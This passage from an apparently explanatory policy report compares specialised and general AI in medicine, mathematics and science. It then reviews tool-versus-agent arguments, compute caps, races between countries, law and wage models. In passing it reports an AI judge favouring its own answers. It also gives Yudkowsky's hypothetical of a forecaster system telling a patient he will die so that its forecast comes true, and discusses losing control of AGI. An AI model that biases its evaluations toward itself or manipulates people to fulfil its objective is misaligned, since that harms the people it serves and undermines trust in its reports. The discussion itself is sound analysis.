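| Physicians | 12 at one institution, three for each answer | 149 in 36 US states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Who ran it | NYU Langone researchers | University researchers, with OpenEvidence collecting the data |
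| Which did better | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues report the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two equal in the rest, so OpenEvidence led by 30 points. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence led by 25 points on accuracy, 39 on quality of sources, and amounts in between on the other measures. Its lead on accuracy falls to about 10 points if only ratings of "much better" count.

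None of the researchers had ties to OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. But the company helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It sent the first emails four days after the NYU study appeared. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The median rating took about two minutes, so physicians could form an impression of two medical answers but hardly had time to check them.

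OpenEvidence wants the journal to retract the NYU study and alleges that the researchers hid a conflict of interest. The company says they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate objects that the sample was small and that nobody else can reproduce the study, because the researchers published only some of the questions.

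The source of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Doctors may send different questions to ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, and each study drew its real questions from the kind of system that won. But this can't explain all of it, because both studies also used HealthBench, OpenAI's public test, and still disagreed. On HealthBench questions, the physicians in Feng's study favoured OpenEvidence by 14 points on accuracy.

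The use of AI judges at NYU is another possible cause, though a weaker one than it seems. When Feng and colleagues asked three general models to grade the answers that the physicians had graded, GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own, but the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The studies also used different scoring methods and different versions of two of the general models. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little guidance on how to answer, and concede that better instructions might have improved the models' results.

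OpenEvidence is itself a language model trained on medical literature, so its success is evidence for adapting a model to doctors' needs, not for building one without general abilities. Adam Rodman, a physician not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

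### Reading medical images

Zhong and colleagues compared 18 general and medical models on 12 public image datasets covering radiology, pathology, skin and eyes. Where possible, they paired each medical model with a general one of similar design and size.

Some models had to diagnose disease. Their score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Other models answered yes/no or multiple-choice questions about an image, and their score is the percentage they got right. The table gives the average lead or deficit of the general models.

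| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of model as supplied | 4 points behind (may be chance) | 7 points behind |
| General model adapted, medical model as supplied | 18 points ahead | 9 points ahead |
| Both adapted, on types of image unfamiliar to the medical model | 5 points ahead (may be chance) | 6 points ahead |

Adapting a model took little training. For diagnosis, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. On one set of chest X-rays, this raised the general models' average score from 50.4%, no better than guessing, to 84.5%.

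The second row of the table reflects a choice hospitals face between buying a medical model and adapting a general one with their own data. It is not a fair test of medical training, because only the general models were adapted. In the third row both kinds of model were adapted, but on types of images that the medical models had not been trained to read. None of the three comparisons adapts both kinds on images the medical models were trained to read, where medical training should help most. The adapted X-ray reader is also a specialised tool, since its classifier only reads X-rays, so the study mostly supports making specialised tools out of general models.

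Medical models show little advantage in tests with text either. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tests models on the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Meditron3-70B, the best of the medical models, only matched a general model with a fifth as many parameters. The top model, the general DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored just 3.43 out of 5 for how well its answers matched the specialists'. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that, among small models, the medical one was better at summarising patients' notes, while general ones were better at answering questions with fixed answers.

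### What specialised systems have achieved

AlphaFold remains the clearest success. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, which can take months or years to determine in a laboratory. Scientists had already measured many thousands of shapes, so DeepMind had examples to learn from and a way to score each prediction. The AlphaFold database now covers more than 200 million proteins. However, knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards developing a drug, and AlphaFold is less reliable for the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

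The strongest clinical evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read every scan in the group screened by the usual method, while in the other group AI rated the risk on each scan and a second radiologist read only those with the highest risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

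The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that radiologists using AI found about 29% more cancers at screening. For every 100 cancers found between screenings under the usual method, the AI group had about 80 more found at screening but only 12 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier meant those women could start treatment sooner. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial therefore shows that AI helps radiologists find more cancer with less work, but it does not show that AI saves lives.

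Specialised AI designed rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one program to choose a protein for the drug to act on and another to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. Insilico Medicine (September 2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib works well enough to approve, and a single success would not show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed.

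### Proofs and calculations by general models

In mathematics, specialised systems led for a time. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind had built for mathematics, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold.

General models then began to produce research results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a mathematician who would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and not specialised in mathematics.

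An early version of the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra then produced ten more results, ranging from sphere packing in many dimensions to cryptography and quantum games. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at about $2,000. The range of subjects is a good argument for generality even within mathematics, because a tool built for sphere packing would have been no use for the other nine.

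OpenAI used a stronger internal model for the Navier–Stokes proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after starting. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of general models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a breakthrough in August and rushed out their own results when OpenAI announced its proof. So people using general models as assistants were also making progress, though more slowly.

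On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection from the same internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is working to release the model, which suggests that it is general but does not show how much of its training focused on mathematics.

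Google DeepMind used a general model in a more specialised setup. In December its system proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) describes a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

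In physics, the evidence comes from a model the public can use. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its correct answers were initially marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

These results show that general models can do research in mathematics and physics, but not that generality was necessary. None of them came with a comparison against a mathematics-only system that had used as much computing power. A proof can also be correct without being of much use yet. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians have struggled to learn anything from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Engineers may have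 to wait years for practical uses, if any come at all, according to Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*

### Which promised benefits need general systems

Specialised tools do best when developers know in advance what goes into a system, what should come out and how to score the results. Screening scans, predicting protein shapes and transcribing speech are all tasks of this kind. Many medical benefits that patients would notice soon, such as earlier diagnosis, also come from such tasks.

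General models are ahead of specialised tools in open-ended research, where a scientist has to decide which question to ask, borrow ideas from other fields and notice when an unexpected result matters more than the original plan. But their best results come from an unusual kind of research, in which answers are easier to check. A mathematician may need ideas from any field to find a proof, but a computer can then check it in hours. The physics problems also had definite answers. Research into whether a drug slows ageing is different, because a computer cannot confirm the result in hours.

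The largest benefits that AI companies promise are mostly open-ended. Amodei's forecast for medicine depends on many more discoveries like CRISPR, and developers can't train a tool on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Radical life extension, which accounts for most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation, is even harder for a specialised tool because scientists don't yet agree on how to measure ageing. Very fast economic growth would require AI to do most kinds of cognitive work, including jobs too rare or varied to build a separate tool for.

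Supporters of specialised tools can answer that people would provide the general intelligence. Biologists choose the questions and use AlphaFold for one step, much as they use a microscope. Whether this is enough depends on what holds biology back. If it is a shortage of good ideas, as Amodei believes, a general system that produces ideas could speed up the whole field. If the main delays are slow experiments and clinical trials, better tools for those steps might achieve nearly as much. Results so far do not settle this, since AlphaFold is a specialised system, rentosertib came from specialised systems, and general models have not yet achieved as much in biology as in mathematics.

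Needing a general system is also different from needing AGI, since the models that produced the 2026 proofs are not AGI by Aguirre's definition. Many of the proofs did not need much autonomy. The average result in the October collection took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that people can buy, and Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI no longer used thousands of agents for each result. A passive system, which Aguirre's proposals could allow, might have found many of the same proofs. A rule that allowed only narrow tools would have ruled out all of them.

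## Whether a society could keep to specialised tools

A society that preferred specialised tools would still have to stop companies and other countries from building something more general or more autonomous. Researchers have debated since at least 2012 whether AI would remain a tool.

### The 2012 exchange about tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, now called MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a future AGI goals that were safe to pursue. Karnofsky objected that an AGI might not need goals at all. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

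In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows the user the result, while the agent takes the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they could build a system that only does the calculation. He imagined a "tool-AGI" with general rather than specialised ability and no autonomy, much like the Scientist AI that Bengio later proposed.

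Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, doubted that showing people a plan would make it safe. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rests on a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, scientists could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would work. People would end up carrying out such plans on trust. Instructing an AI to explain its plans accurately could also go wrong. A system scored on whether its forecasts came true might tell a patient that he would soon be dead, which would prove correct if he killed himself on hearing it.

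Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally just gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. Engineers leave people out when requiring human approval has more drawbacks than benefits. He allowed that a passive planner might turn out to be the best design, but he did not think this was obvious.

Karnofsky had anticipated that someone might build an agent to gain power over rivals. He replied that such a person would also ignore the institute's safety research, so the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute fairly, but it means the tool AI approach depends on enforcement as well as design.

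The chatbots of 2022 to 2024 were more general than any earlier software, and most of them only responded to users. Passive general AI is therefore clearly possible, which supports one of Karnofsky's points. But in 2025 developers began selling agents built on the same models.

### Why developers turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. Gwern argued that agents are worth more to their users and that a system that can act also learns better.

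The first step relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a person's share of the time is *h*, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. As AI improves, people therefore account for more of the remaining delay. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of checks by a person. AI that did the other nine hours of work instantly would make the job ten times faster. After that, the only way to save more time would be to drop the checks.

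Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because their human members made mistakes. Customers also mostly want the outcome, as when a traveller wants to be at her destination and directions are a substitute. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

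Products since 2025 largely support this, at least in programming. Anthropic says that Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release in 2025. The tasks have also grown longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, also attributes this trend to demand, saying that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it. However, Microsoft sells Copilot Cowork with approval steps, which suggests that many employers still want a person to check the work.

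Gwern then makes the stronger claim that an agent can in principle do anything a tool can, since it can always choose not to act, and that it does better whenever acting helps it to learn. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs on the order of a thousand tests if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. Similarly, AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by predicting moves from human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

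Several of the advances since 2024 involved training of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers or actions, and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent training has not focused on that setting. The test also has too little early data to rule out an acceleration.

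Gwern's second step is weak because a system can learn by acting without the finished product having to act in the world. AlphaGo played millions of games on a simulated board, and a person could have used it purely for advice. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and could still be sold as a question-answering tool. Many of the actions on Gwern's list are internal, such as spending longer on a hard problem or choosing which examples to study, and a policy of keeping to tools could allow all of these internal actions. The step does show why passive systems are easy to turn into agents. A model that has practised completing long tasks during training already has most of an agent's skills, even if the company sells it only as a tool.

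### General models underneath specialised tools

Avoiding agents would still leave general models in place, because they may be the cheapest way to make specialised products. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a general model and $1 million to adapt it to each job, while a specialised model of the same quality costs $50 million to train from scratch. For *N* products, the general route is cheaper if

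1,000 + *N* < 50*N*,

which is true from the 21st product onwards. A company that sells to hundreds of professions would save most of its costs. The advantage disappears for tasks like predicting protein structures, where general training helps little and a specialised system is cheap.

Under these conditions, a legal assistant, a billing assistant and a diagnostic assistant could all be built on one general model, even if the market offered only such specialised products. The developer would still have the general system on its own servers. Its staff could use it without the products' restrictions, and a thief who copied it would get all its abilities. A ban on selling general assistants would therefore leave much of Aguirre's concern unaddressed. Banning the underlying model would address it but would make many of the tools more expensive or worse.

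Developers could instead try to remove abilities that a product does not need. Moonshot, a Chinese company, attempted something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. According to InternetUA's report on the release (2026), Moonshot also removed such material from the reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep the model's general programming skill.

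The effect was modest. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

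Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model that can find a bug to fix it is close to being able to exploit it.

The case is weaker evidence against narrowing a model from the start. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking probably remained. Programming also overlaps unusually closely with hacking, and a developer might find it easier to remove virology from a legal assistant. Even a successful removal could be temporary in an open model, because users can train it on the missing material and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

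### What a compute cap would hold back

Aguirre's proposed cap on training computation avoids the difficulty of defining a narrow tool, because an inspector can count chips and operations without judging what a model is for. Its main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a test is

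score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 results gives each model one number for ability, which the researchers can compare with the computation used to train it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, puts the result at about six times less training computation each year for the same ability.

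The table assumes that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ operations today, the cap Aguirre proposes, and that sixfold improvement continues. The last column also assumes a 90-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 |
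| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 250 |

It would be hard to hide 320,000 chips and their power supply, but 250 chips would fit in an ordinary server room. To keep the capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level each year. After five years it would be about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, close to the amount of training compute at which the European Commission's guidance begins to treat a model as general-purpose. By then the cap would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

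The rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, was threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given ability, including later training, and finds that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Training that takes 10²⁷ operations would fall below Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over four years at the threefold rate, about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, and just over a year at the sixtyfold rate.

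A cap could also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this progress as depending partly on spending on computation, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If they are right, the sixfold rate would fall once spending stopped growing. But they assume that AI cannot improve its own software without additional hardware, and such self-improvement is one of the cases a cap is meant to prevent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also points out that many new methods help mainly in very large training runs. Developers below a cap would benefit less from these methods, though a cap as high as 10²⁷ would still allow most of the benefit.

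The same reasoning suggests restricting a company's total computation for research as well as the size of any single run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI agents multiplied a company's research labour by ten, progress would be ten times as fast if its computation grew to match, but only about 3.5 times as fast if computation stayed fixed. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence supports rules restricting research computation. Aguirre's cap on each training run would not restrict it, because a company could still run thousands of smaller experiments.

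Anthropic published figures in December 2026 that make a cap on single runs look weaker still. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Each of those models used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's cap would allow, although they were far more capable than the leading models of early 2025.

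backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a developer outside the agreement might need much less hardware than negotiators assumed. A reply on the same page notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But even if the largest models still need a visible cluster, slightly weaker ones apparently do not.

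In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but describes drawbacks to using loss as the limit, mainly that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149.

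Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is a particular problem for supporters of tools, because models learn to act during reinforcement learning. A limit meant to slow AGI could therefore encourage companies to build agents from smaller models.

### Races between companies and countries

A company that builds only specialised tools can lose its customers to one that builds more general systems. The leading developers are close together. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best model improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the group spanned about four months of progress. A company that paused development for half a year to make its system more controllable could fall out of the leading group, and might lose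 investors and staff to competitors.

Law can solve this part of the problem, because it binds all companies in a country at once. Some companies say they would welcome coordination. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to Amodei's call for developers to coordinate on the pace of the most advanced work, and in it Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators see its internal systems and data. These proposals would slow AGI development for a time, but would not replace AGI with specialised tools.

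The race between the United States and China is harder to stop, since no legislature governs both. If the US allowed only specialised tools, Chinese companies could continue developing general models, and they are not far behind. Constantin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Once a Chinese company has published a general model's weights, as Moonshot planned to do by 4 November, Americans can download it even if American companies stop making such models. Supporters of the race argument conclude that a country that held back alone would give up the benefits of AGI without preventing its risks.

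China has its own reasons for restraint. In October, according to InternetUA, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and limiting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. If it fears AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure, it might accept mutual limits on such systems. But export rules would not commit China to forgoing AGI at home.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre rejects the assumption that winning the race to AGI would be worth much. He argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. To keep its lead, the winner would have to leave more and more decisions to the system, until its leaders were like a chief executive who can only click "yes, go ahead". If he is right, a government would gain nothing by winning, and it would be in each government's own interest to refuse to build AGI.

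How much this changes the incentives depends on what the other side does. Let *c* be the probability that whoever builds AGI stays in control of it. Suppose a government values having its own controlled AGI at 100, a rival having one at −50, anyone losing control at −1,000, and both sides keeping to tools at zero.

If the rival keeps to tools, building AGI is worthwhile only if

100*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*) > 0,

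which requires *c* to be above 91%. A government that took Aguirre's argument seriously would not build.

If the rival will build AGI anyway, holding back is worth −50*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*), while racing, with an even chance of winning, is worth 25*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*). Racing is better however small *c* is, because disaster is equally likely either way. Holding back becomes better only if the race makes developers careless. With *c* at 50%, this happens once racing lowers the chance of control by about four percentage points.

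Aguirre's argument therefore gives two governments a strong reason to make an agreement and keep it, but a much weaker reason for one of them to stop alone. Both governments also have to accept the argument, because one that wrongly believes it can control AGI will race just as hard as one that is right. The argument is strongest for systems well beyond human ability. Below that level, AI can give its owner advantages, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, so each further step may look worthwhile. Aguirre also warns that a government would fear a rival with a controllable AGI, which presumes that such a system would be valuable.

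An agreement would also need verification. At today's efficiency, inspectors could look for very large data centres. The sixfold annual improvement in efficiency would make that harder each year, so an agreement based on counting chips would work best if made early. Later agreements would depend more on inspecting companies from the inside.

### Where current law draws the line

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models are general-purpose. They must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers and report serious incidents. None of this prevents a developer from making a model more general. Other parts of the act regulate AI according to how it is used.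 A system that ranks job applicants faces strict requirements whether it is specialised or general, and most social scoring is illegal.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also mentions generality. It covers models "designed for generality of output" that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It requires developers to be open about safety and places heavier duties on the largest companies. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, and McCandlish acknowledges that the threshold can miss capable models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, though this would probably bring more of its own models under the rules.

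Congress has three major AI proposals before it, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model is released. These powers depend on how advanced or dangerous a model is, so a general model that satisfied the regulator could be sold, as it could under most of Aguirre's tiers.

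The SAFE AI Act comes closest to holding AI below a chosen level. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If the number of operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, a capability that needed 10²⁷ operations when the law passed would need about 7 × 10²⁵ by then.

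## Jobs and wages under specialised and general AI

Current law lets companies keep making AI more general, so workers are likely to face specialised tools and general systems at the same time. Both can take over paid work. AGI raises a further problem because economists' usual reasons for expecting displaced workers to find new jobs assume that people stay better than machines at something.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

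Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Suppose a company employs ten full-time clerks who spend half their time entering invoices and the other half chasing late payments and settling disputes. If software takes over the invoices and nothing else changes, the company needs only five clerks.

Two effects can add work for the clerks. Automation lowers the company's costs, so it can cut prices and win customers. If business grows by half, late payments and disputes take up 300 hours, enough for seven or eight clerks. The company may also create new tasks for people, such as checking the software's payments for fraud. Another 100 hours of that work would bring the total back to ten clerks. Their pay depends partly on whether the new mix of tasks needs more expertise than the old one. Acemoglu and colleagues base their five kinds of technology on this distinction.

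Displaced workers have usually found other work, but often worse work. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, writes that the computers bought by offices and factories could do any task that a programmer could write down as rules, which covered much of what clerks, bookkeepers and machine operators did. They could not do work whose rules nobody knew, such as planning a patient's cancer treatment or cleaning a hotel room. Doctors and lawyers gained because computers brought them information faster. Many people who would once have become clerks went into cleaning, catering or security, and the extra competition pushed down wages that were already low. Britain's handloom weavers had fared no better when factories wiped out their workshops after 1815, and working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

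If machines could do every existing task, displaced workers could not count on new kinds of jobs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that a new job usually recombines old steps. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output she wants, writes an instruction, reads the result and tries again. People could do these things before generative AI existed, so a machine that could do the old steps could do the new job too.

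People could still have jobs, because computing costs money and companies would hire a person wherever that was cheaper. But the cost of computing would then limit workers' wages.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, a stricter definition than matching skilled people at most cognitive work. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do the tasks that need less than a certain amount of computation, and only people can do the rest. That amount rises every year. Doing more of one task cannot easily make up for doing too little of another.

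Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, software and computing power), *L* the amount of labour and *A* the general level of productivity. With the value that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations for how easily one task can substitute for another, output is

*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*).

As the share of tasks that machines can do (Φ) rises, the same machines are spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as the ratio of capital to labour, *K*/*L*, is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), meaning that each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. Once Φ is too high for this to hold, companies can use an extra worker or an extra machine interchangeably. Output is then *A* × (*K* + *L*), and a unit of labour earns *A*, the same as a unit of capital.

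The table applies these formulas to Korinek and Suh's starting values, in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. The figures are new calculations, with the starting wage and output set at 100.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output, capital unchanged | Wage, capital unchanged | Wage, capital doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 156 |
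| 80% | 131 | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 131 | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 131 | 36 | 36 |

Without more investment in capital, further automation raises total output but lowers wages. Investment can reverse the fall in wages. With twice as much capital, wages are 19% higher even when 80% of tasks are automated. But once machines can do every task, no amount of investment can reverse the fall.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. The 5-year and 20-year dates come from a forecast that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

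| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

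In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The last scenario matters most for a policy of keeping to specialised tools, because wages collapse even though AGI never arrives. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may fall if automation happens too quickly, even if it never becomes complete.

Korinek and Suh's model also covers the case where some tasks always remain that machines cannot do. By their formula, with the values from their simulations, wages then keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest at 9%, so workers gain from faster automation up to that rate. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages end as low as they would under AGI.

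These percentages depend heavily on the assumed values, and in the main version of the model all workers are alike. Several changes to the assumptions also alter the result:

- If production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages do worse. In a simulation where this resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.
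- If AI speeds up research, *A* rises, and wages rise with it.
- If a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing after machines become able to do everything.
- If a society approaching AGI slows automation down, workers may gain a lot, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, asks where wages settle in the long run. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with computers, including physical and social work. Some of this work may still be too expensive to automate. For instance, a machine might need an enormous amount of computing to make up for lacking a good therapist's human touch. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of computing grows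 without limit.

In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

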